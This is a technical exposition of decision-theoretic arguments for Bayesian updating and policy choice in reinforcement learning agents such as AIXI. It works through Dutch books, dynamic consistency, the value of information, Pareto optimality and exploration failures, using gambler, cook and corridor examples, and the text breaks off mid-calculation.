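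Fuchs and Schack (2011), in *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence*, credit the philosopher Ian Hacking with first noticing this gap. They illustrate it with a physicist who measures the polarization of 4,000 photons and records each result as a zero or a one. Under his prior, the order of the results is irrelevant. He finds about 2,000 of each, so by conditioning he should bet on the next result at nearly even odds. Then he notices that his record matches the first 4,000 binary digits of π, and he feels like betting at 0.99 that the next digit will match too. Fuchs and Schack argue that this bet would not be inconsistent.

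An agent with AIXI's prior would not face this choice. A short program prints the digits of π, so the π hypothesis has had positive weight from the start, and conditioning alone would lead the agent to accept it. A designer who uses a shorter list of candidate environments may leave out the true one, in which case conditioning only moves weight among wrong hypotheses.

### The Dutch book over time

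A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, each of which an agent regards as fair, that together lose the agent money whatever happens. The philosopher David Lewis devised a version in which the agent makes some of the bets before the evidence arrives and the rest afterwards, and Paul Teller published it first.

Suppose an agent gives evidence E a probability of 0.5 and hypothesis H a probability of 0.8 given E. But it plans to set its probability for H to 0.6 if it learns E. A bookmaker who knows the plan proposes three trades, each at the agent's own price at the time:

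- Called-off ticket: the agent now pays 0.8 for a ticket that pays 1 if H is true. If E turns out false, the bookmaker refunds the price.
- Side ticket: the agent now pays 0.1 for a ticket that pays 0.2 if E is true.
- Resale: if E is true, the agent later sells its ticket on H back for 0.6.

| | E and H true | E true, H false | E false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called-off ticket | +0.2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Side ticket | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
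| Resale | −0.4 | +0.6 | 0 |
| Total | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Without the side ticket, the agent would lose 0.2 if E was true and break even otherwise. The side ticket spreads that loss over both cases. In general, the agent loses P(E) times the gap between its conditional probability and its planned posterior. Fuchs and Schack use a side ticket half as large. With these numbers, the agent would then lose 0.15 if E was true and 0.05 if it was false.

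If the planned posterior is too high, the agent instead sells the ticket on H first and buys it back later at a higher price. In Talbott's example in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* (2008), the agent sells at $0.50 and buys back at $0.60, and a side ticket that costs $0.02 and pays $0.10 turns this into a certain loss of two cents. *The (Relevant) Logic of Scientific Discovery* (2021) also gives the converse theorem: if an agent announces that it will condition, and does so, no finite set of such bets guarantees it a loss.

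The bookmaker can arrange the trades only if he knows the agent's updating strategy. The same work cites the philosopher Bas van Fraassen for the point that an agent can therefore escape the argument by not announcing one. Fuchs and Schack give the analogy of an investor who buys 500 shares at $20, changes his mind overnight and sells them at $18. He has lost $1,000, but cutting his losses is not irrational. Buying the shares would have been foolish only if he had been certain at the time that he would value them at $18 the next day.

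Bayes' rule therefore follows only for an agent that is certain now which probability it will adopt if it learns E. The physicist had no such plan for what to believe on finding the digits of π. An agent that is unsure how it will react faces a weaker constraint, van Fraassen's *reflection principle*. If it supposes that its later probability for H will be q, its present probability for H, given that supposition, must also be q. Its present probability must therefore equal the average of its possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. An agent at 0.5 can expect to move to 0.4 or 0.6 with equal chances, but it can't expect to stay at 0.5 or move to 0.6 with equal chances.

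A computer program meets the stricter condition more easily than a person does, because its updating rule is in code that its designer can read. The program probably won't encounter a bookmaker who has also read the code, but the certain loss still indicates a fault, because the agent's earlier and later choices together form a plan that is worse in every case than making no trades.

### Sticking to a plan

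The same conclusion follows from dynamic consistency, without a bookmaker. Suppose the same agent will be able to buy a ticket on H for 0.7 if it learns E. Its expected gain today from planning to buy is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.05, so it plans to buy. When it learns E, it adopts its posterior of 0.6, expects to lose 0.1 on the ticket, and abandons the plan, even though it made the plan for this case.

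*Dynamic consistency*, in the definition of Galanis (2021), requires that a plan is optimal by the agent's later preferences if and only if it was optimal by its earlier ones. *Consequentialism* requires that later preferences do not depend on past actions, on payoffs the agent has missed, or on events that did not happen. For an agent that maximises expected utility at both times, these two requirements lead to Bayes' rule in a few steps:

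1. Take two plans with the same payoffs unless E occurs. Let d_s be the difference between their payoffs in state s, for each state in which E is true.
2. With prior p, the agent now prefers the first plan when Σ p(s) d_s is positive.
3. By consequentialism, only the states in which E is true matter after E has occurred. With later probabilities q, the agent then prefers the first plan when Σ q(s) d_s is positive.
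4. Dynamic consistency requires the two sums to have the same sign for every possible list of differences. Each sum describes a flat boundary through the origin, like the one that separated accepted from rejected bets, and the boundaries coincide only if p and q point in the same direction.
5. So q(s) is a multiple of p(s), and since the q(s) sum to one, q(s) = p(s)/P(E).

Epstein and Schneider (2003) describe this equivalence between dynamic consistency and Bayes' rule as well known. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, prove a version of it and call dynamic consistency the primary justification for Bayesian updating.

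The same requirements support the sure-thing principle (P2). Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, describes an urn of amber, blue and green balls from which someone draws one ball. If it is green, the agent receives x. Otherwise the agent learns that it is not green and bets on either amber or blue. Consequentialism requires that the choice between those bets not depend on x, because green is no longer possible. Dynamic consistency requires the agent's earlier ranking of the two plans to match that choice, so the ranking cannot depend on x either, which is what P2 demands. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, uses this connection to build a set of axioms that yields both expected utility and Bayesian updating.

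*Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian* (Epstein and Le Breton, 1993) replaces Savage's P2 with dynamic consistency and keeps his other axioms. The agent must still act on a single probability distribution and update it by Bayes' rule. According to Hanany and Klibanoff, this result does not assume full consequentialism, because the agent's later preferences may depend on what its chosen act would have yielded if the evidence had been different.

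Anyone who still rejects P2 has to give up another principle. Hanany and Klibanoff give up consequentialism so that an agent with a set of priors can keep to its plans. Siniscalchi gives up dynamic consistency and studies *consistent planning*, an idea from the economist Robert Strotz, in which the agent foresees its later choices and picks the best plan it will actually follow. Siniscalchi acknowledges that such an agent may turn down free information.

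For the gambler with two machines and two pulls, trying the uncertain machine first is worth 1.3 if she updates correctly, against 1.2 for staying with the safe machine, which always pays 0.6. Suppose instead that her belief about the uncertain machine would stay at one half whatever it paid. She foresees that she would go back to the safe machine after any result, so trying the uncertain one is worth only 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. She therefore stays with the safe machine and never sees the payout she would have misinterpreted. A bookmaker waiting for that payout cannot exploit her, but her faulty rule still lowers her expected reward by 0.1. When an agent chooses its own observations, its updating rule matters even for observations it never makes, because the rule affects whether they look worth making.

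### Expected accuracy

In 2006 the philosophers Hilary Greaves and David Wallace gave an argument that involves neither money nor plans of action. It scores beliefs by how close they are to the truth. One such score is a penalty of (1 − x)² for giving a true hypothesis probability x, and x² for giving a false hypothesis probability x. If the agent plans to adopt probability x for H when it learns E, its expected penalty in that case, judged by its current probabilities, is

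0.8 (1 − x)² + 0.2 x²

The penalty is lowest at x = 0.8, where it is 0.16, compared with 0.20 at the planned posterior of 0.6. The agent therefore expects to be more accurate if it plans to condition. This holds for every *strictly proper* score, meaning any score under which every agent expects its own current probabilities to do better than all others.

Like the other two arguments, this one uses the prior to evaluate the plan. It gives an agent a reason to plan to condition, but no separate reason to an agent that has already ended up at 0.6, because 0.6 now has the best expected score by that agent's own credences. This is less of a problem for a designer than for a person, because the designer chooses the updating rule before the agent sees any data.

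### What the arguments assume about evidence

All three arguments need the following conditions:

1. The possible observations form a *partition* that the agent knows in advance, so that exactly one of them will occur.
2. The agent knows which of them did occur.
3. Holding a belief does not change the facts the belief is about.

All three arguments for updating by Bayes' rule make substantial assumptions. The Dutch book requires the agent to learn E whenever E is true, because the first ticket has to lapse exactly when the resale will not happen. The dynamic consistency argument compares plans, which need one instruction for each possible observation. The accuracy argument averages over the same observations and treats the truth of H as fixed while it varies x. In a 2019 abstract reproduced on PhilArchive, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow stresses that the Dutch book theorems depend on non-trivial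 assumptions about which evidence the agent might acquire.

An agent can reach the wrong posterior by conditioning on a fact it inferred from an observation instead of on the observation itself. Suppose exactly one of three eggs is rotten, and each is equally likely to be the one. A helper who knows which it is always points to a good egg among the second and third, and tosses a coin if both are good. He points to the third. A cook who conditions on "the third egg is good" gives the first egg a probability of 1/2 of being rotten. But "the second egg is good" and "the third egg is good" can both be true, so they do not form a partition. The helper's two possible actions, pointing to the second egg and pointing to the third, do form one, so the cook should condition on which action he took. He points to the third egg with probability 1/2 if the first is rotten and with probability 1 if the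 second is, so the correct probability for the first egg is 1/3. This is a version of the Monty Hall problem. A reinforcement learner avoids the mistake if it conditions on the exact observation it received and its hypotheses include the process that generated that observation.

The second condition fails when the agent treats a reading as a fact. If the kitchen is dim and the cook misreads one test in ten, he can condition only on "it looks as if the egg floats", not on "the egg floats". The egg looks as if it floats with probability 0.82 if it is rotten and 0.18 if it is good. His probability that the egg is rotten then rises from 0.1 to about 0.34, instead of to 0.5.

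### When the agent's choices affect the evidence and the facts

The observations an agent might make depend on what it does, so it has no single partition of them until it chooses an action. If the cook puts the egg in water, he will see it either float or sink. If he breaks it into a saucer, he will see whether it is good, and if he throws it away, he will see neither. His probability of seeing the egg float depends on whether he plans to test it, and so does the fair price of a side ticket on that observation.

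Fixing the policy first solves this problem. A full description of how the world would respond to every action, combined with one policy, determines exactly one history. So for any given policy, the possible histories of a given length form a partition, and the three arguments apply to that partition. Each probability has to refer to the action as well as the observation, as in "the probability that the egg floats if the cook puts it in water".

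The third condition is harder to secure. Greaves (2013) discussed cases in which confidence affects success, such as a man about to leap a chasm whose chance of getting across equals his confidence that he will. With confidence x, his expected penalty under the squared score is

x (1 − x)² + (1 − x) x² = x (1 − x)

This is zero at both x = 0 and x = 1, so either extreme is perfectly accurate, regardless of what he has learned from earlier leaps. Michael Caie, also in 2013, argued that such cases can even favour breaking the laws of probability. One example is a statement that is true exactly when the agent gives it a probability below one half. Giving the statement 0.5 and its negation 1 incurs a total penalty of 0.25, while any two probabilities that add up to one incur at least 0.5.

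An agent's beliefs influence the world whenever it acts on them. A cook who thinks the egg is rotten throws it away, and so ensures that he won't eat a six-egg omelet. The usual remedy is to apply the arguments for Bayes' rule only to beliefs about which environment the agent is in and what would follow from each action. The uncertain slot machine's odds, for example, don't depend on what the gambler believes about them. This remedy works as long as her beliefs can affect the environment only through her actions, but fails if something in the environment can read or predict her beliefs.

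### Whether an action is evidence

An agent that acts also learns that it has acted. There are two ways to treat this information. If the action counts as an *intervention*, the agent learns nothing from it except through the observations that follow. Each candidate environment ν starts with a weight w(ν), and a history of actions a and observations e multiplies this weight by

ν(e₁ | a₁) × ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) × …

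If the action counts as *evidence*, each hypothesis λ also predicts what the agent will do, and its weight is multiplied by

λ(a₁) × λ(e₁ | a₁) × λ(a₂ | a₁e₁) × λ(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) × …

Both are applications of Bayes' rule, so the arguments for conditioning cannot decide between them. Ordinary AIXI uses the first.

Whether an agent treats its own choice as evidence or as an intervention can change what it does. Suppose the gambler has one pull left. One machine pays a certain 0.6, and she gives the uncertain machine an even chance of paying 1. She suspects that whoever trained her knew whether the uncertain machine would pay, and trained her to choose it nine times in ten if it does and one time in ten if it doesn't. If she treats her choice as evidence, choosing the uncertain machine raises her probability that it pays to 0.9, so she prefers it to the certain 0.6. If she treats her choice as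 an intervention, the probability stays at 0.5 and she plays the other machine. The evidential calculation is reliable only if her training governs this choice. If she chooses by doing the calculation, those frequencies may no longer describe her behavior.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defends the evidential approach for agents that live among similar agents. Its main example is the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two identical copies of an agent each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns a higher reward whatever the other copy does, so an agent that treats its choice as an intervention defects. An agent that treats its choice as evidence expects its copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates, because mutual cooperation gives each copy a higher reward than mutual defection. The paper argues that such similarities are common, since agents may come from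 the same base model or independently arrive at similar solutions. It also notes that AI agents built on foundation models already predict actions and observations together.

An agent with a joint prior of this kind has to learn about the world and itself at once. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies "joint AIXI", which replaces AIXI's mixture over environments with a universal mixture over whole sequences of actions and observations. Joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its own hypotheses, so none of them describes how it chooses. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

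They find that the mixture can fail to learn one of the simplest environments, in which each observation copies the action before it. For some sequence of actions, the probability the mixture assigns to the correct next observation does not converge to one, and the probability it assigns to the whole sequence of correct observations falls to zero. AIXI's usual mixture cannot fail in this way, because the copying rule is one of its candidate environments and keeps its weight whatever the actions are.

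The failure depends on the fact that the universal mixture's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than one. Wyeth and Hutter show that rescaling them to add up to one lets the mixture learn every deterministic environment in its class, even with adversarial actions. They doubt that this result extends to environments with randomness, but leave the question open. They also do not show that joint AIXI would behave badly in use, since its own policy might never produce the harmful sequence of actions.

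They mention another mixture that keeps the joint hypotheses but weights each one only by how well it predicted the observations, not the actions. This mixture gives any sequence of observations at least as much probability as AIXI's usual mixture does, up to a constant factor, so it does learn the copying rule whatever actions the agent takes.

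## Extending the derivation from single bets to whole policies

The four betting axioms concern an agent that bets on something it cannot affect. A reinforcement learner takes many actions, and they change what it will see. Sunehag and Hutter therefore extend the derivation to a single action that changes the outcome, and then to a sequence of actions.

### An action as a choice between environments

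Suppose the cook can keep an egg for a week in the fridge or on a shelf. Whether it stays good depends on where he puts it, so he can't rely on a single probability for "the egg will be good". In their 2011 paper, Sunehag and Hutter treat the two actions as two separate environments, each with its own outcome. Let x_i be his payoff if he uses the fridge and outcome i occurs, and y_j his payoff if he uses the shelf and outcome j occurs. They define him as preferring the fridge with payoffs x to the shelf with payoffs y if he would accept a bet that pays x_i − y_j when the fridge's outcome is i and the shelf's is j.

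That is an ordinary bet, so the axioms supply a probability r_ij for each pair, and he prefers the fridge when

Σ r_ij (x_i − y_j) = Σ p_i x_i − Σ q_j y_j

is positive. Here p_i is the total probability of outcome i in the fridge, and q_j is the total probability of outcome j on the shelf. The agent therefore acts on one distribution for each action, which is the paper's Proposition 18. If the cook gives an egg a 0.95 chance of staying good in the fridge and 0.7 on the shelf, and a good egg is worth 1 to him and a rotten one −5, the fridge is worth 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.7 and the shelf 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8.

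Only the totals p and q affect the choice, so the cook doesn't need an opinion on whether an egg that kept in the fridge would also have kept on the shelf. Completeness is therefore less demanding than it was for the gambler, who had to rank sixteen acts, some of which depended on what both machines would have paid. The axiom about sure profits is also weaker, because it now applies only when the worst payoff of one action is better than the best payoff of the other.

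### A sequence of actions as one choice

An agent that picks a policy at the start makes only one choice. With two actions and two possible observations at each step, a three-step policy specifies an action at seven points: at the start, after each of the two possible first observations, and after each of the four possible pairs of observations. There are therefore 2⁷ = 128 three-step policies. A ten-step policy specifies an action at 1,023 points, so there are about 10³⁰⁸ ten-step policies.

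Sunehag and Hutter treat each policy like one of the cook's two actions. Each policy has its own distribution over the finitely many histories it could produce, and each history has a total reward. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected total reward. In Proposition 21, they apply the same reasoning partway through a history, using probabilities conditional on the history so far.

The four axioms alone do not guarantee that the distributions for different policies are consistent with each other. A gambler could give the uncertain machine a 0.4 chance of paying on her first pull if she plans to leave after a zero, and a 0.5 chance if she plans to stay regardless. This breaks none of the axioms, but no environment behaves that way, because the next observation can depend only on the history and the current action. Sunehag and Hutter include that restriction in their definition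 of an environment.

Later in the same paper they use a construction that avoids the problem. They list the candidate environments and treat a policy as a bet on which of them is the true one. If the true environment is ν, policy π pays its value there, V(π, ν). The axioms, with the continuity condition that infinite lists require, then supply a weight w_ν for each environment, and the agent picks the policy with the highest

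Σ w_ν V(π, ν) = V(π, ξ)

where ξ is the mixture. All policies now share the same weights, so their predictions agree wherever the policies do. If the list contains all computable environments and shorter programs get more weight, the result is AIXI.

The agent can choose its policy once or recompute it at every step. Its value at the start is the expected reward before step t plus

γ^(t−1) × Σ ξ(h | π) V(π, ξ, h)

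where the sum runs over the histories h that could have occurred by then, and ξ(h | π) is the probability of h under π. A policy that does worse than it could after some history of positive probability has a lower total. So the policy that is best at the start is still best later, provided that the agent updates ξ by Bayes' rule and keeps the same γ.

### Where the reward and the discount factor come from

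This derivation takes the reward and the discount factor as given. Other researchers have asked which goals a designer can express with them at all. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences between probability distributions over histories. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms give each history h a utility u(h). That utility might depend on the whole history in a way that no sum of step-by-step rewards can match, so they add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same step t in front of two histories A and B must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t):

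u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Let B be the empty history, with utility zero, and write r(t) for the utility of the single step t. Then

u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) u(A)

Applying this repeatedly turns the utility of a history into a discounted sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences can be represented this way if and only if they satisfy all five axioms.

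Some sensible-looking goals violate the independence axiom. A designer might want a taxi to earn as much as possible, provided its expected score on a separate safety measure is not negative. A plan that fails this condition on its own may meet it when mixed with a safe enough plan. The designer can therefore prefer plan A to plan B but reverse that preference once both are mixed in equal parts with the same third plan, which the axiom forbids.

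Using the same discount factor at every step is another restriction. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, derives from seven axioms a discount factor that depends on the state and the action. It can exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the distant future eventually stops mattering. In his example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths and can jump down a level but never climb back. He assigns values of 100, 0 and 50 to staying on the low, middle and high paths, and further values to routes that include jumps. No fixed γ below 1 reproduces all of these values in a model with three states, and γ = 0.9 puts two of the paths in the wrong order. Pitis also shows that a fixed γ can always reproduce the value of the best policy. The errors affect comparisons between inferior policies, and those comparisons matter to an agent that cannot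 find the best one.

Bowling and colleagues point out that Sunehag and Hutter's axioms concern the agent, while their own concern the goal. The two sets are compatible because deriving a prior requires only a total for each history, however the discounting is done. But the axioms about goals start from known probabilities, so accepting them gives a designer no reason to think that the agent must have a single prior.

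### Exploration without an exploration rule

Suppose the gambler with the two machines is now less hopeful and gives the uncertain machine a 0.4 chance of being the kind that always pays 1. The safe machine still pays 0.6 each round. With three rounds to play, each policy is a bet on which kind the uncertain machine is. After trying the uncertain machine, she stays with it if it pays and goes back to the safe one if it does not, except under the last policy in the table.

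| Policy | Total if it pays | Total if it does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play the safe machine | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.80 |
| Try the uncertain machine in round 1 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.92 |
| Try it in round 2 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.76 |
| Try it in round 3 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.60 |
| Always play the uncertain machine | 3.0 | 0 | 1.20 |

The best policy tries the uncertain machine immediately, although its expected payout in that round is only 0.4. Because the agent compares whole policies, the value of a policy that explores first includes the benefit of using the result to make later choices.

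With n rounds, trying the uncertain machine first is worth 0.4n + 0.6 × 0.6(n − 1) = 0.76n − 0.36, and staying with the safe machine is worth 0.6n. Experimenting is worth more when n is above 2.25, so she should experiment if there are at least three rounds. With two rounds, experimenting is worth 1.16 and staying safe is worth 1.2. If play never ends and rewards are discounted by a factor of γ per round, experimenting is worth (0.4 + 0.36γ)/(1 − γ) and staying safe is worth 0.6/(1 − γ), so she should experiment if γ is above 5/9 (about 0.56).

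Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, say a major advantage of the Bayesian approach is that an agent can consider the value of what it will learn when choosing an action. Their running example is an online shop that sees how customers respond only to the products it suggests. The shop's posterior records everything it has learned so far, and it can choose suggestions by expected profit given that record, including profit from what it will learn. The drawback is that this takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to plan over all the states of knowledge it might reach as well as the states of the shop.

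A rule that explores for its own sake can do worse. In their 2015 paper, Sunehag and Hutter describe one option with a return between 0 and 0.3 and another with a return between 0.7 and 0.8. Some algorithms have phases in which they pick the more uncertain option, so they would take the first, even though its highest possible return is below the second's lowest. An agent that maximises value has no reason to take the first option unless it would reveal something useful about later choices.

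### What free information is worth

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent maximising expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before it decides. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces earlier versions to an unpublished note by Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Savage's 1954 book.

For each act j and possible observation k, let f(j, k) be the contribution that k makes to the expected utility of j. It is the sum, over all hypotheses, of the probability that the hypothesis is true and k occurs, multiplied by the utility of j if the hypothesis is true. An agent that decides now must pick one act for all observations, so it gets

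max_j Σ_k f(j, k)

An agent that looks first can pick a different act for each observation, so it gets

Σ_k max_j f(j, k)

The expected utility of choosing an act after an observation is never lower than that of choosing before it, because the agent could always pick the same act whatever it saw. It is higher unless a single act is best for every observation.

Suppose the gambler has one pull left, and someone offers to show her for free whether the uncertain machine pays. Without looking, she expects 0.6. If she looks, she expects 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76, so the look is worth 0.16. Before n rounds of play, it would be worth 0.16n. If she has to find out by playing, there is a 0.6 probability that the machine doesn't pay and she gives up 0.6 in the first round, an expected loss of 0.36. Her net gain is then 0.16n − 0.36, which is negative for one or two rounds. Good's theorem covers only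 the 0.16n term because it assumes that the information is free.

Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* sets out the theorem's other assumptions, one of which is that the experiment leaves everything relevant unchanged. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello violates this assumption when he lights a match to check that it is dry, which leaves it useless when he needs it later. A reinforcement learner's experiments are actions in the world, and some of them use up the thing it wanted to know about or remove options it would have needed. The theorem compares choosing now with choosing later from the same options, so it gives no guarantee in such cases.

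The agent must also expect to update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act, and it must treat its own choice as an intervention. The earlier example of the gambler who could not learn from the payout shows why the first condition is needed. For the second, Skyrms uses a version of Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected it to also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. She offers a free look inside the closed box, and her predictions are just as reliable for agents who accept. An agent that treats its choice as evidence will refuse, because it knows that after looking it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and being an agent that takes both is evidence that the closed box is empty. The designs in which an agent predicts its own actions can therefore lead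 it to avoid free information.

Always gathering more information can be a bad policy, even when each observation is free. Skyrms notes that if free information never runs out and the agent can postpone its decision for any finite time, an agent that always accepts more information never acts. An agent therefore has to evaluate its whole plan for observing and deciding, as the gambler does when she compares policies.

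### Pareto optimality and the complete class results

A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every candidate environment and better in at least one. Trying the uncertain machine in round 2 is not Pareto optimal, because trying it in round 1 earns 3 instead of 2.6 if the machine pays, and the same 1.2 if it does not.

A Bayesian agent that gives every environment a positive weight is always Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Such a policy would have a higher weighted average, so the agent would have chosen it instead. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* treats Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal.

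Complete class theorems give a result in the other direction. Abraham Wald proved the best-known versions in the 1940s. We can plot each policy as a point, with one axis for its value in each environment. If the agent can also choose between policies at random, the space between the points is filled in. When the list of environments is finite, this produces a convex region with a flat surface touching it at every Pareto optimal point. The direction of that surface gives non-negative weights, which form a prior under which the policy at that point is best. In the three-round game, always playing safe is best if the prior probability that the uncertain machine pays is at most one third, and trying it at once is best if that probability is at least one third. An agent that wants to avoid wasteful policies therefore loses nothing by considering only Bayesian ones.

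This is a good argument when the list of environments is short, but we can learn very little about AIXI from it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that every policy is Pareto optimal in any class that contains all of AIXI's environments. The proof gives each policy a set of "buddy environments" that reward it and punish the others. Suppose the gambler adds to her list a rigged casino that pays only those who play the safe machine first and the uncertain one second. In that casino, trying the uncertain machine in round 2 beats trying it in round 1, so waiting until round 2 becomes Pareto optimal. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out that buddy environments need only finitely many hidden states, so the problem also affects much smaller classes.

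The rigged casino also weakens the complete class result. If the gambler is nearly certain that she is in it, the formerly wasteful policy maximises her expected reward. With enough environments on the list, almost any behaviour is optimal under some prior, including never exploring. So under both results, what counts as rational behaviour for an agent as general as AIXI depends almost entirely on the choice of prior.

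### Rewards the agent never receives

As with single bets, an observer has to vary the rewards to identify a prior. The gambler's choice to try the uncertain machine in the three-round game shows only that she gives it at least a one-third chance of paying. If the observer raises the safe payment from 0.6, she will stop experimenting when it reaches two thirds, because

0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 × (2/3) = 2 = 3 × (2/3)

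and that reveals her prior of 0.4. A gambler whose safe machine always pays 0.6 never faces these choices.

The construction that treats policies as bets on the true environment requires even more, because the agent must judge every list of payoffs, with one payoff for each environment. When the reward function is fixed, most such lists are not the values of any policy. Many environments on AIXI's list also give the same predictions for everything that will actually happen to AIXI, so no experience could settle a bet between them. The cook's version, with one distribution for each action, avoids those bets but needs the extra condition that makes the distributions fit together.

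Pitis faces a similar difficulty with his axioms, since an agent only chooses between futures that start from the state it is in. He answers that the comparisons his axioms require are less hypothetical for the designer, who can set the agent's internal state to anything. The same reply helps here, because someone who writes a general-purpose program can run it on any reward function in simulation and check whether its choices are consistent.

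### Planning too short a distance ahead

Sunehag and Hutter say that their strict axioms suit an agent that can optimise the plan for its entire life. Most agents can't do this. Suppose the gambler will play 1,000 rounds but can only plan two rounds ahead. In each round, she expects 1.16 if she tries the uncertain machine and 1.2 if she plays the safe one, so she plays the safe one. She learns nothing about the uncertain machine, so she makes the same choice every round and ends with 600. If she had planned for all 1,000 rounds, she would have tried the uncertain machine at once and expected 759.64.

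Each of her two-round decisions satisfies the axioms, but her behaviour as a whole does not match her beliefs. Over 1,000 rounds, always playing safe is the best policy only for someone who thinks the uncertain machine has less than about a 0.15 per cent chance of paying, but she puts the chance at 40 per cent. An observer who knew the true number of rounds and assumed she was rational would conclude that she was extremely pessimistic.

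A player who knew which machine was better would play it from the start, so the short horizon would do her no harm. MC-AIXI-CTW makes random exploration moves to deal with its short horizon, but an agent that does this no longer follows the policy that the axioms justify. Sunehag and Hutter instead loosen the axioms for agents that have to decide step by step.

### Outcomes of actions the agent did not take

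The bet that compares the fridge with the shelf pays x_i − y_j, so settling it requires both outcomes. Sunehag and Hutter therefore imagine one observation from each environment in their definition. But with one egg, the cook sees the outcome in the fridge or on the shelf, not both.

This undermines one reason for accepting the axioms. A bookmaker cannot collect on a bet that nobody can settle, so bets on the pair pose no real threat of a sure loss. But the cook still has to choose where to put the egg, and he gets the result of that choice. It is reasonable to ask that his choices be consistent as the payoffs vary, and consistency is enough to give him the two distributions p and q. The extension therefore still holds under partial feedback, as a theorem about choice.

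Like the gambler who never tried the uncertain machine, the cook loses the means of correcting a mistake. If he underrates the shelf, he uses the fridge every week. Bayes' rule will then change his estimate for the shelf only if he thinks the fridge eggs are evidence about it, and a consistent prior can treat the two as unrelated.

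## Testing whether the Bayesian agent finds the best policy

Whether a Bayesian agent learns to act well depends on whether its predictions become accurate and whether accurate predictions lead it to good actions. It provably does very well at learning to predict accurately.

### Accurate predictions along one path

If the true environment μ has weight w in the agent's mixture ξ, then ξ gives every history at least w times the probability that μ gives it. The ratio of the true probability to the agent's probability therefore never exceeds 1/w, which is 2 if w is one half. If the agent's predictions stayed worse than the true probabilities, this ratio would tend to grow without limit, so the predictions have to improve.

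The statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a strong version of this in 1962. If the prior gives the truth positive weight, then with probability one the agent's predictions *merge* with the true probabilities, meaning that the largest gap between the two, over all events in the entire future, shrinks to zero. Sunehag and Hutter use the theorem to show that the agent also learns the value of its own policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the largest gap is d, the error in its estimate of that value is at most d/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and d = 0.001, the error is at most 0.01.

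However, each policy has its own distribution over histories, and the theorem covers only the policy that the agent follows. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out, some other policy may be worth far more, and the agent may never find out.

### A corridor with six rooms

Sunehag and Hutter illustrate this with six states in a line, pictured here as rooms along a corridor. The agent starts in room 1 and moves one room left or right at each step. If it tries to walk through the wall at either end, it stays where it is. A step earns 0 if it ends in room 1 and −1 if it ends in any of rooms 2 to 5. The two candidate environments differ only in room 6, where each step that ends there earns +1 in the good environment and −1 in the bad one.

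Sunehag and Hutter don't put numbers on the agent's choice, but we can work them out by counting the first reward in full. In the good environment, a trip to room 6 costs 1 for four steps and then earns 1 forever:

−(1 + γ + γ² + γ³) + γ⁴/(1 − γ) = (2γ⁴ − 1)/(1 − γ)

Staying in room 1 earns nothing, so the trip is worthwhile if γ⁴ is above one half, which means γ above about 0.841. In the bad environment, the agent needs five steps to discover the bad news. It then turns round and passes through four more costly rooms, so it loses 1 on each of nine steps:

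−(1 + γ + … + γ⁸) = −(1 − γ⁹)/(1 − γ)

An agent that gives the two environments equal weight makes the trip only if the average of these two values is positive. That requires 2γ⁴ + γ⁹ > 2, so γ must be above about 0.929.

| γ | Trip in the good environment | Trip in the bad environment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −0.90 | −4.33 | −2.62 |
| 0.90 | +3.12 | −6.13 | −1.50 |
| 0.95 | +12.58 | −7.40 | +2.59 |

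For values of γ between 0.841 and 0.929, the best policy in the good environment is to walk to room 6, but the Bayesian agent stays in room 1. Each step there earns a reward of 0, which has probability 1 in both environments, so Bayes' rule leaves each weight at one half and the agent faces the same choice again with the same beliefs. Its predictions are perfect from the first step, but with γ = 0.9, the value of its policy in the good environment stays 3.12 below that of the best policy.

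Equal weights are not an especially gloomy prior. At γ = 0.9 the agent would need to give the good environment a weight of more than 0.66 before it set out. A prior that favours simpler environments doesn't help, because the good environment is no simpler than the bad one. (Sunehag and Hutter's text at one point names the bad environment as the one where exploring is optimal, but this is evidently a slip.)

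### Giving up after bad luck

The agent in the corridor never experiments, but even an agent that experiments can stop too soon. Suppose the gambler's safe machine pays 0.6 on every pull. The second machine is either good, paying 1 on 80 per cent of pulls, or a dud that never pays. She assigns each possibility a probability of one half, and γ is 0.9. A single payout would prove that the second machine is good.

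Let q be her current probability that it is good. If she pulls it once and leaves after a failure, she can expect

0.8q × (1 + 0.9 × 8) + (1 − 0.8q) × 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 + 2.24q

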